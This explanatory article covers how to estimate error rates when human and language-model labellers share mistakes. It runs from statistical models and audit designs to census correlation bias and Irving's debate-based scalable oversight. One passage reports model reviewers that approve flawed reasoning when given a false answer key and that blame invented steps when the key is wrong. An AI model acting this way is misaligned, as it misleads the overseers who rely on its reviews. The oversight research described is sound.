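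To get this result, Corrada-Emmanuel searched about 100 ways of dividing up the features for one that made the classifiers nearly independent, and accepted lower accuracy as a result. A company that buys labels from two language models and an expert cannot divide up what they have learned in this way.

Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues also proposed a stronger test with four labellers. They conjectured that if all four possible trios give the same estimates, then no two or three of the labellers have correlated errors. Their experiments gave this some support, but they did not prove it for labels. The conjecture fails when all four share an error, as the last example in this section shows.

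### One language model asked ten times

Asking one language model the same question several times is a cheap way to get more labels. A latent class model can treat the answers as coming from separate labellers, but a language model that mislabels an item will often make the same mistake every time.

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven language models judge whether answers to reasoning questions agreed with a reference answer. They used 250 items and three versions of the prompt, asked for each judgment ten times, and compared the judgments with human labels. On the items that were half right and half wrong, ten judgments carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

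They first fitted a standard latent class model, which assumes conditional independence. It underestimated the total error rate (false acceptances plus false rejections) in all 42 combinations of language model, prompt and item set. Its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate never contained the rate calculated from the human labels.

A false acceptance rate of 20% shows why. If each judgment had an independent 20% chance of accepting a wrong answer, all ten would accept it about once in ten million times. If the language model instead always accepts the same fifth of wrong answers and always rejects the rest, the rate is still 20%, but each one gets either ten acceptances or none. Under the independence assumption, such consistency is plausible only if errors are very rare, so the estimated error rate falls towards zero.

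Zhang and Martinez's alternative is a beta-binomial model. It gives each item its own chance of acceptance and assumes that, among items with the same true label, these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. One extra number, the correlation between two judgments of the same item, controls how widely the chances spread. The assumed curve partly replaces ground truth. The labels alone can't distinguish an item that the language model wrongly accepts ten times out of ten from one that it rightly accepts ten times out of ten, so only the curve determines how many of each to expect.

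Zhang and Martinez prove how many judgments per item the method needs. If the correlation is known, three are enough. If it is unknown, four are necessary but not always sufficient, and five are enough for almost all values of the error rates and correlation. When the correlation reaches 1, all judgments of an item are identical and no number of them is enough.

On the balanced set of items, the beta-binomial intervals for the false acceptance rate contained the value from human labels in 90% of cases. They managed this partly by being about 12 times as wide, with an average width of 53 percentage points. The method was also less reliable when judgments were highly correlated, even in simulations in which its assumptions held. In these, the true total error rate was 25%, and each item had ten judgments:

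| Correlation between judgments | Estimate assuming independence | Beta-binomial estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.8% | 24.8% |
| 0.25 | 22.9% | 25.4% |
| 0.50 | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| 0.75 | 8.2% | 15.0% |
| 0.90 | 3.3% | 6.3% |

The real language models had correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 on the balanced set, so many of them fall in the range where the correction recovers only part of the missing error.

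The beta-binomial model also has to assume that the language model accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. This was false in seven of the 42 combinations, all of which involved the harder items and a prompt that withheld the reference answer. In those seven, the fitted model ranked items worse than chance would, because it had right and wrong answers reversed. Revealing the true labels of a tenth of the items greatly improved the estimates of how many answers were right, but did not help identify which ones.

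### Judges that lean on each other

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, include the dependence between judges in the model. The Ising model comes from physics, where it describes magnets whose atoms tend to line up with each other. For judges who vote 0 or 1, it has this form:

P(votes | true label) ∝ exp(Σ hⱼJⱼ + Σ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ)

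Here Jⱼ is the vote of judge j, hⱼ is that judge's tendency to vote 1, and Wⱼₖ is the coupling between judges j and k, with each pair counted once. A positive coupling makes two judges more likely to vote 1 together. For example, a coupling of 0.4 multiplies the odds that one judge votes 1 by about 1.5 when the other votes 1.

If the couplings are the same for both true labels, the best rule is still a weighted vote. If they differ, the pattern of agreement is also evidence about the true label. A conference poster by Balasubramanian and colleagues gives an example with three judges, two of whom tend to agree when the true label is 0 and disagree when it is 1. If those two vote 1 and the third votes 0, the majority label is 1, but 0 is more probable in this example because the agreement between the two is evidence for 0.

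The paper tested the method with ten language models from four developers, fitted without any true labels:

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Ising, same couplings | Ising, couplings depend on label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a passage to a question | 80.4% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Toxicity of a comment | 69.5% | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Accuracy of a news summary | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

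These are large gains. For toxicity, a label counted as correct if at least half of the human annotators had chosen it, so any mistake the judges shared with those annotators also counted as correct. The summary result is stronger evidence because the wrong summaries were written to contain factual errors.

The method needs many judges. When couplings depend on the label, three judges give 13 unknowns but only seven free shares, and it takes five judges for there to be as many shares as unknowns. Balasubramanian and colleagues haven't proved that their fitting procedure finds the right couplings, because their theorems assume the couplings are already known.

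In one of those theorems, the judges agree almost unanimously on items with one true label, but their shared answer is wrong about half the time. Someone who knows the couplings can classify the items almost perfectly by looking only at whether the judges agreed. But a person who assumes the judges are independent could easily mistake the two groups of near-unanimous items, one for each answer, for the two true labels.

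The estimated couplings fit the earlier finding that changing the model family helps only a little. The poster reports that couplings are consistently higher within a developer's models than across developers, but the two DeepSeek models are an exception, with a coupling of 0.098 on summaries against 0.111 across developers. On relevance, the average across developers was 0.375, slightly below the range of 0.397 to 0.475 within developers.

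The paper also discusses latent-factor models, which attribute dependence between judges to a hidden trait of the item, such as its length, that affects every judge. These models assume the judges are independent once the true label and this trait are fixed. Such a model can separate two hidden influences on the votes, but someone still has to say which is the truth and which is the shared bias.

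### Several imperfect labels and no gold ones

Social scientists often care less about individual labels than about a result calculated from them, such as whether officials conceal complaints that accuse them of wrongdoing. Egami and Shin's method estimates such results from three or more imperfect labellers. Such methods usually assume that labellers err independently, but this one allows them to share errors if the cause appears in the data. If every language model struggles with long texts, for instance, the analyst can include text length.

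To show when this is possible, Egami and Shin reproduce a known result, which they credit to Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009). For two possible labels, the labellers' error rates are identifiable under these conditions:

1. Once the true label and the observed features of an item are fixed, the labels are all independent of one another. The observed features include every other variable in the analysis.
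2. For almost every combination of features, both true labels have a probability above zero.
3. The labellers can form three non-empty groups whose Kruskal ranks add up to at least 6. A group's rank is 2 if its pattern of answers has a different distribution for the two true labels, and 1 if not. All three groups must therefore contain some information about the true label.
4. A rule chosen in advance determines which of the two recovered classes is which. For example, the analyst may assume that one named labeller flags hostile comments more often than harmless ones, whatever their features.
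5. The recovered probabilities are measurable functions of the features, a technical condition.

To identify the final result as well, every labeller must distinguish the two true labels by at least a fixed margin, and the analysis must have a single solution when run on the true labels.

The method then converts each label into a number that, like the true label, averages 1 over hostile comments and 0 over harmless ones. If a labeller flags 90% of hostile comments and 20% of harmless ones, a flag becomes (1 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2), or 1.14, and no flag becomes −0.29. Egami and Shin combine the numbers from at least three labellers in a way that cancels most of the effect of small mistakes in the estimated error rates.

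In a simulation of political advertisements in which the labels were independent by design, the method's 95% intervals contained the true value 94.8% of the time with three labellers. Intervals from a majority vote of the same three did so only 1.8% of the time. A test on 1,412 real complaints to Chinese officials is more informative, because nobody arranged for the errors to be independent:

| Source of labels | Estimated effect | How often the 95% interval contained the expert result |
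|---|---|---|
| Experts, all complaints | −1.039 | |
| One language model at a time | −1.869 to −0.388 | 15–57% |
| Three language models, Egami and Shin's method | −0.844 | 86% |
| Language models corrected with 500 expert labels | −1.279 | 98% |

The method did much better than any single language model, but somewhat worse than it would have if its assumptions held. The comparison treats the experts as correct, so it cannot count errors that the experts share with all three language models.

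Egami and Shin recommend choosing labellers with different sources of error. They allow labellers within a group to depend on each other in any way, as long as there are three groups that are independent of each other. GPT-4 and GPT-5 could form one group, two Claude models another and an open-source model the third. In the example with two cheap labellers and one expert, putting the cheap labellers in one group would leave only two groups, one too few. With four or more labellers, an analyst can also check whether different subsets give the same result, but Egami and Shin warn that agreement does not establish independence.

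### When the error rates come from elsewhere

A project that already knows both labellers' error rates can calculate their shared error rate without assuming independence. Rearranging the earlier formula for two possible labels gives s = (c + r − d)/2. In the first example with 10,000 comments, error rates of 10% and 4% and a disagreement rate of 8% give a shared error rate of 3%, which matches the correct count of 300. *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) does this calculation separately for each true label. It also notes that without an answer key, one can check only whether an evaluation is consistent with the labels, not whether it is true.

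The error rates have to come from somewhere. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, estimate a language-model judge's rates from a sample that people have checked, then use them to correct the judge's verdicts on a larger set. If the judge accepts a share q of all answers, a share s of right answers and a share α of wrong ones, then the share of answers that are right is:

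θ = (q − α) / (s − α)

Suppose 700 of 1,000 answers are right, and the judge accepts 95% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. It accepts 78.5% of all answers, and the formula recovers the true 70%. Now suppose the people who check the judge accept every right answer but also 60 of the 300 wrong ones, and the judge accepts those same 60. Measured against their labels, the judge appears to accept only 25% of wrong answers instead of 40%. The corrected estimate becomes 76%, which is the share of answers that the people accepted.

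The same formula can correct for the human checkers' errors. They accept 76% of all answers, including 100% of right ones and 20% of wrong ones, so the true share of right answers is (0.76 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or 70%. Choi and colleagues extend their framework to imperfect human checking. But estimating the 20% requires a better reference, which brings back the regress Obradović acknowledged.

Even with perfect human labels, this kind of correction is often not worthwhile. Choi and colleagues tried 56 pairings of one language model judging another on a set of text questions. Only six pairings needed fewer human labels for calibrating the judge than for checking a random sample of the answers directly, and none did on a set of questions with images.

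### An error that every labeller makes

With four or more labellers, comparing trios, testing the spare shares and fitting couplings can often detect dependence among some labellers by contrasting them with the rest. These methods can't detect an error that all the labellers share, because there are no others to contrast them with.

Suppose irony reverses the meaning of 500 comments out of 10,000, so that the insults among them are friendly banter and the compliments are insults. Every labeller misses the irony, and each independently misreads the apparent meaning of 10% of all comments. Given what a comment appears to mean, their labels are independent, so the latent class model fits perfectly and every trio of labellers gives the same estimates. The estimated error rate is 10% for each labeller, but the true rate is 14%, because each is wrong on 950 of the 9,500 ordinary comments and 450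 of the 500 ironic ones. Using forty such labellers instead of four would make the estimates more precise but leave them at 10%.

The mirror image is again the cause. The counts would fit equally well if every labeller swapped the two labels on every item, and analysts rule that out by assuming that labellers are right more often than not. A shared error swaps the labels on only some items, so an assumption about overall accuracy doesn't exclude it. Recording which comments are ironic and using Egami and Shin's method would not solve the problem either, because every labeller flags harmless ironic comments more often than hostile ironic ones. The fourth condition therefore fails, and the method picks the wrong solution for the ironic comments.

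Adding one labeller who understands irony is not enough either. Suppose an expert recognises the irony in all 500 ironic comments but makes independent labelling errors on 10% of all comments. The expert's labels contradict the apparent meaning of 1,400 comments: 950 ordinary ones labelled wrongly and 450 ironic ones labelled correctly. A latent class model fitted to everyone's labels therefore estimates the expert's error rate at 14% and everyone else's at 10%, when the true rates are 10% for the expert and 14% for everyone else. The expert's labels are also independent of the others' given the apparent meaning, so the tests of independence still pass.

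## Checks that could fail differently

The expert who understood irony looked like the least accurate labeller because the statistical methods compared labellers only with one another. To find an error that every labeller makes, an auditor needs evidence unaffected by that error. It might come from a person who hasn't seen the labels, an item whose answer the auditor already knows, or records collected for another purpose. The reason the labellers chose the same wrong answer affects what this evidence can reveal. One labeller may have seen another's label, they may all have relied on the same training, guidelines or evidence, or the item may mislead anyone.

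### Retesting a sample of the agreements

In 1998, Meier suggested extending discrepant analysis by sending the resolver a random sample of the agreements as well as the disputed items. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, worked out how to estimate a test's accuracy from the results. In their invented example, two tests have classified 3,000 specimens, and a resolver that never errs retests 200 specimens from each combination of results:

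| New test | Reference test | Specimens | Retested | Positive on the resolver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 1,800 | 200 | 190 |
| Positive | Negative | 600 | 200 | 80 |
| Negative | Positive | 200 | 200 | 30 |
| Negative | Negative | 400 | 200 | 30 |

The resolver contradicts 5% of the double positives and 15% of the double negatives. If those rates hold across both groups, there are 90 + 60 = 150 shared errors, and discrepant analysis would have found none of them. The same scaling gives 2,040 specimens with the condition. The new test detects 1,950 of them, so its sensitivity is 95.6%, compared with the 90% measured against the reference test.

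The design uses the resolver 800 times. Hawkins and colleagues calculate that a plain random sample would need about 1,450 resolver tests for the same precision. The first two tests reduce the number needed by sorting the specimens into groups whose members are more alike.

In the earlier example with 10,000 comments, the two labellers agreed on 9,200, and 300 of those labels were wrong. Suppose the auditor draws 200 of the agreements at random:

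| Resolver | Shared errors found, on average | Chance of finding none | Average estimate of all shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 6.5 | 0.1% | 300 |
| Catches a fifth of shared errors | 1.3 | 27% | 60 |

With a perfect resolver, the sample will almost certainly show that shared errors exist, but it gives only a rough estimate of how many. If the resolver finds seven, the estimate is 322, with a 95% interval from about 160 to 650. Halving the width of that interval would take about four times as many retests. But if there were only 30 shared errors, the sample would miss all of them more than half the time, even with a perfect resolver.

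The second row is more worrying because the auditor can't tell it from the first. An auditor who finds no errors and assumes that the resolver is perfect will conclude, with 95% confidence, that the agreements contain at most about 140 errors, when they actually contain more than twice that many.

The choice of resolver determines which errors the sample can expose. A second expert who hasn't seen either label can expose errors that the first expert copied. If the second expert also learned from different textbooks and follows different guidelines, the check can expose errors from shared training. For an item that would mislead anyone, the resolver needs evidence that the labellers lacked, such as the wax apple itself if they saw only a photograph of it. Hawkins and colleagues say that most applications have no exact resolver. An auditor can still run a third imperfect test on the sample,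 but interpreting the results requires a vote or a latent class model, which brings back the problem of dependent errors.

### Planting items with known answers

An auditor can measure how many shared errors a resolver catches by planting some. If the auditor mixes 100 extra comments into the sample with labels it knows are wrong, and the resolver corrects 20, the catch rate is 20%. Dividing the 1.3 natural errors found on average by this rate gives 6.5, which scales up to the correct total of 300.

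This adjustment works only if planted errors are as hard to catch as natural ones. If the planted errors are easier and the resolver corrects 80 of the 100, the auditor will divide 1.3 by 0.8 and estimate about 75 shared errors, a quarter of the true number. The adjustment will also have made the auditor more confident in that estimate.

Planting can expose all three causes. If reviewers see a wrong suggestion beside each planted item, as they did in the experiment with greenhouse gas figures, the auditor learns how often they accept it. A planted item can also mislead everyone who reads it without misleading its maker. Someone who buys a wax apple and photographs it knows it is wax, however convincing the photograph. But the maker has to think of using a wax apple, and people are unlikely to plant items in their own blind spots. Knight and Leveson similarly suggest that testers overlook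 the same cases as programmers. Planted items also take time to make and check, and they stop working once reviewers learn to recognise them.

Projects can use existing collections of marked errors instead of making their own. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains five datasets of long solutions to questions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, with experts' notes on what was wrong. Language models made all the errors in the medical dataset without being asked to. In others, experts wrote flawed solutions, or models introduced flaws on request and people reviewed them. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that deliberately introduced flaws are always somewhat artificial, and that the mix of errors may differ from what a deceptive model would produce.

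One of their results suggests how planted errors could mislead an auditor. Models and human experts read arguments about whether a computer program was correct and tried to identify what was wrong with the flawed ones. The best model succeeded 77% of the time and the experts 60%. On arguments that reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons, the figures fell to 40% and 26%. Experts also agreed less about what was wrong with those arguments, so some of the apparent misses may be legitimate differences of opinion. Even so, an auditor who plants only errors that lead to wrong conclusions would probably overestimate how many errors a reviewer catches when the conclusion is right.

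Natural errors avoid the problem of artificiality but take a lot of work to collect. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, had three language models each solve 79 difficult physics questions in numbered steps, then located the first false step, if any, in each solution. Of the 237 solutions, 83 had a wrong answer and 24 had the right answer despite an error along the way. The error undermined the argument for the answer in only two of those 24. One question asked, among other things, whether a resonance frequency of a violin rises or falls when the player fits a mute. The model answered "down" because an amplitude decreases, which is the wrong quantity, but the frequency also falls.

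The study also shows why reviewers should not see the known answers that an auditor uses to score them. Eight language models checked the solutions for errors. Their average balanced accuracy (the mean of the share of flawed solutions they flagged and the share of sound ones they passed) rose from 63.7% to 79.6% when they had the correct final answer. But a rule that only compares final answers, without reading the reasoning, would have scored 88.8%. Having the correct answer helped the reviewers catch 30 percentage points more of the flawed solutions whose final answer was wrong. For flawed solutions whose final answer was right, detection showed no sign of improvement (a change of −8 points, with an interval from −20 to +3). An auditor who looked only at the overall score would have thought the reviewers had become much better at checking reasoning.

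### Hiding the answer from some reviewers

An auditor who suspects that reviewers copy the cheap label can hide it on a random selection of items and compare the disagreement rates. Suppose 120 of the 300 shared errors in the 10,000 comments occurred only because the reference labeller saw the cheap label. Hiding the label on a random half of the comments would turn about 60 of those errors into disagreements. The disagreement rate would be 8.0% where the label was shown and 9.2% where it was hidden. The margin of error on that difference is about 1.1 points, so detecting this much copying takes nearly the whole dataset. Detecting a large effect, like the one in the vaccination study, takes far fewer items.

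Some of the extra disagreements are errors the reference labeller would have copied, but in others the cheap label is right and seeing it would have prevented a mistake. A resolver has to settle the new disagreements, and the project loses any time the suggestions would have saved.

Hiding the label from the auditor can't expose errors that both labellers would make anyway, and these made up most of the shared errors in the lung pathology trial. An unaided answer, like the fresh labels in JABER, helps only if its bias differs from that of a review.

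Yeadon and colleagues ran a sharper version of this test on seven of their model reviewers. They gave the reviewers 82 flawed solutions with wrong answers and told them that each wrong answer was known to be correct. The reviewers flagged errors 66 percentage points less often than when they were given the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they were given no answer.

The drop included errors that the reviewers could find unaided. In 177 cases, a reviewer without any answer had correctly identified the first false step. The same reviewer passed the solution in 2 of those cases when given the true answer and in 98 when given the false one. Better reviewers were not protected from this effect, since Claude Fable 5, the most accurate without an answer, flagged 83% of the flawed solutions unaided and 19% when given the false answer that supported them.

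The researchers also reversed the test, giving reviewers a wrong answer with each of 50 sound solutions. The flagging rate rose by 58 points. In 165 of the 199 newly flagged cases, the reviewer blamed a step in the reasoning rather than just noting that the final answers differed. So when a reviewer points to a specific mistake, that is weak evidence that the mistake exists.

These reviewers were models, so the effect in people could be quite different in size. But wrong answer keys are common enough for the problem to arise outside experiments. Yeadon and colleagues judged the official answer wrong or physically defective in 16 of the 99 questions they examined closely. If a model gives the same wrong answer as the key, a reviewer who has the key is likely to approve the model's reasoning.

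### Separate arms and a masked judge

Yeadon and colleagues combined human and AI judgements to make their own reference labels. Physicists annotated 174 of the 237 solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 annotated all 237, GPT-5.5 argued against its verdicts, and Claude replied. GPT-5.5 also wrote independent annotations, and Claude gave final verdicts after seeing all of this material. The lead author then settled disagreements between the human and AI labels without knowing which were which.

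A judge who knows where each label came from may favour the physicist's or defer to the machine's. Masking the source prevents this and takes little effort. Keeping the physicists and the language models apart also stops either from copying the other. They are trained differently enough that each might catch errors the other misses, and they did disagree often. They gave the same verdict on whether a solution contained an error 79.3% of the time. When both named a first false step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with about 15% expected by chance.

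The judge resolved only disagreements, so any error that both arms missed stayed in the reference labels. The arms could also share errors because both used the same rules for what counts as an error, and because the people and models that prepared the reference labels could see the correct final answers. Yeadon and colleagues note that seeing the answers could make subtle errors easier to miss in solutions with the right answer, so the count of 24 may be too low.

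The AI arm was not fully independent of the work it was judging, either. GPT-5.5 had written a third of the solutions, and an earlier Claude model another third. The lead author consulted newer models from the same two families while settling disputes. This could have biased some decisions towards the AI arm, even though the sources were masked. The lead author's judgement decided the label on 42 solutions, including 16 of the crucial 24, where the evidence was thinnest. Giving a physicist a random sample of the solutions that both arms had passed, without the final answers, would have tested the part of the standard that masking leaves unchecked.

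### How birth records exposed a gap in the census

The United States census offers the clearest case of outside evidence revealing errors that two separate checks had shared. After a census, the Census Bureau surveys a sample of city blocks and rural areas again and matches the people it finds with the census records. National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) sets out the results in a two-by-two table: people found by both, by the census alone, by the survey alone, and by neither. The last number is unknown, so the Bureau estimates the total by assuming that the two searches miss people independently:

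total = people in the census × people in the survey / people in both

For example, suppose 1,000 men live in an area, and the census and survey each find 900. If they miss men independently, 810 appear in both, and the formula gives 900 × 900 / 810 = 1,000. If they tend to miss the same men, 850 might appear in both. The formula then gives 953, which implies that only three men are missing from both lists when 50 are.

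The Census Bureau runs the census and the survey separately and compiles a separate list of addresses for the survey. This prevents copying, but both may still miss the same people. According to the Bureau's *Decision on Intercensal Population Estimates* (2003), some people avoid contact with government agencies, and others live in unconventional housing that either search could overlook. Statisticians call the resulting error "correlation bias".

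The evidence of this bias came from demographic analysis, which estimates the population from births, deaths and migration, with Medicare enrolment for the oldest people. A man's birth certificate exists whether or not he answers the door thirty years later. Shores (2002), in *A.C.E. Revision II*, compared the number of men per woman in these records with the number in the combined estimate from the 2000 census and its survey. The gap was widest among Black adults:

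| Age | Black men per woman, census and survey | Black men per woman, demographic records | Men added by the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 208,150 |
| 30–49 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 446,904 |
| 50 and over | 0.72 | 0.76 | 149,723 |

The correction keeps the estimated number of women and raises the number of men until the ratio matches the records. For ages 30–49, raising the ratio from 0.81 to 0.89 increases the estimate for men by about 10%. These additions changed the Bureau's estimate for non-Hispanic Black people from a 0.53% overcount to a 1.84% undercount.

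Demographic records can reveal people whom both the census and the survey missed, but the ratio of men to women detects only errors that affect the sexes differently. If the census and survey both missed a tenth of the men and a tenth of the women, the ratio would be unchanged. The Census Bureau had to assume no correlation bias among women. It made the same assumption for children. Yet demographic records implied that the census had missed 2.56% of children under ten, while the survey-based estimate was not significantly different from zero. The Bureau suggests uncorrected correlation bias as one possible explanation for the difference. In 2020, the records again showed a larger undercount of children under five than the survey did, according to the National Academies.

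The records were also too coarse to correct the estimates for other groups reliably. They divided people only into Black and non-Black, so they couldn't show how many Hispanic people both searches had missed. The Bureau estimated the Hispanic undercount at 0.71%, but the estimate would have been 3.17% if correlation bias had been as strong as among Black people. For non-Black men aged 18–29, the records gave slightly fewer men per woman than the survey did. Shores attributed this to inconsistency between the two sources and made no correction.

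Because the sex ratios were national, the Bureau also had to guess how the missing men were distributed among smaller areas. The outside evidence was good enough to show a shared error, but not to correct it for each town. Partly for these reasons, the Bureau decided in 2003 not to use the revised figures as the base for its population estimates.

The main attraction of outside records is that other agencies have already paid to collect them. According to the Census Bureau's *2020 Post Enumeration Survey Overview*, the first follow-up survey, in 1950, cost 20 times as much per unit as the census itself. A comparison with draft registrations, an outside record, had prompted that survey by showing that the census was missing young men.

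### Outcomes, proofs and consistency

Labelling projects can sometimes use a known total in the same way. If tissue tests show that 10% of a group of patients have a disease, and a model and a radiologist both flag the same 6%, both must have missed at least 4% of the group. Comparing the totals doesn't show which patients they missed, and it shows no error at all if they wrongly flag one healthy patient for every sick patient they miss.

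Later outcomes can identify the individual items that the labeller and auditor both got wrong. They can reveal errors from any of the three causes because they don't depend on how anyone read the original evidence. Their main drawback is delay, but they can also be missing for the items that matter. Suppose a model and a loan officer both wrongly judge an applicant unable to repay. The bank refuses the loan, so it never finds out that the applicant could have repaid it.

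In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a formal proof, so an argument that persuades both labellers but contains a gap will fail the check. Writing such proofs takes skill and time, and many labels, such as judgements of hostility, can't be formally proved. Someone must also translate the question into formal language. If they misread it in the same way as the labellers, the proof can be valid and still answer the wrong question.

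Consistency checks are usually cheaper, since they need only more answers from the same labeller. If two judges compare pairs of essays and both favour whichever essay they read first, showing each pair again in the opposite order will make both judges contradict themselves, though this doubles the number of judgements. But if both favour the longer essay, as in Yang and colleagues' example, they will choose the same essay in either order. A consistency check can catch errors from any of the three causes, but only if changing the question produces contradictory answers, so it will miss a mistaken belief that a judge applies consistently.

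### Tolerating errors that nobody has found

Another approach is to accept that some shared errors will remain and try to prevent them from deciding the result. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) applies this to debate, in which two AI systems argue about a claim too complicated for a person to check directly. The debaters break the claim into smaller questions, and people answer some of them. If people are systematically wrong about those questions, the better debater may win with a false claim.

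Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, defends a claim, and the other, Bob, attacks it. Bob may change the human answers to any set of questions up to that fraction, however he likes. If Alice can still win, her argument doesn't depend on any set of answers that small.

Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can replace up to 100 answers. If Alice's case depends on one answer, Bob replaces it and wins. If any one of 150 answers would prove her case, Bob cannot replace them all. Real human errors on 100 or fewer questions then can't defeat her either.

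The rule works the same way whether the errors come from copying, shared training or misleading questions, but it doesn't reveal any of them. Its drawback is that true claims can lose. In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai compares it to asking whether a particular computer program ever stops. Questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob could replace every useful answer. Dai was unsure how far the analogy applies to questions people would debate.

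A full list of the answers Bob wants to replace would be too long to write down. Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob before the debate and asking it about each question separately, after checking on random questions that the copy doesn't reject too many answers. The copy would need to have planned much of the debate in advance, which could be very hard. The guarantee also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving is not confident about what would still hold for realistic ones.

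The fraction ε also depends on which questions count. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer the argument towards that 1%. Most of the human answers in the debate could then be wrong even though the assumption about ordinary questions still held. Developers can measure ε on the questions that trained debaters ask, which they can observe. But they would still have to assume that people are rarely wrong on those questions, which may be unlike any that people have experience answering.

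Dai also asked how anyone could set ε when many of the questions have no known answers to compare with the human ones. Irving offered two options. The first is to have larger teams with more expertise and time answer some of the questions, which gives some information about ε if developers know the relevant distribution of questions. This is an audit by a more expensive reference labeller, so it would miss any error the larger team shares with the original people.

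The second option is to raise ε until the debates stop making useful progress on the intended task, then lower it slightly. Irving admits this "isn't amazing". It finds the largest error rate the method can tolerate, which may be lower than people's actual error rate.
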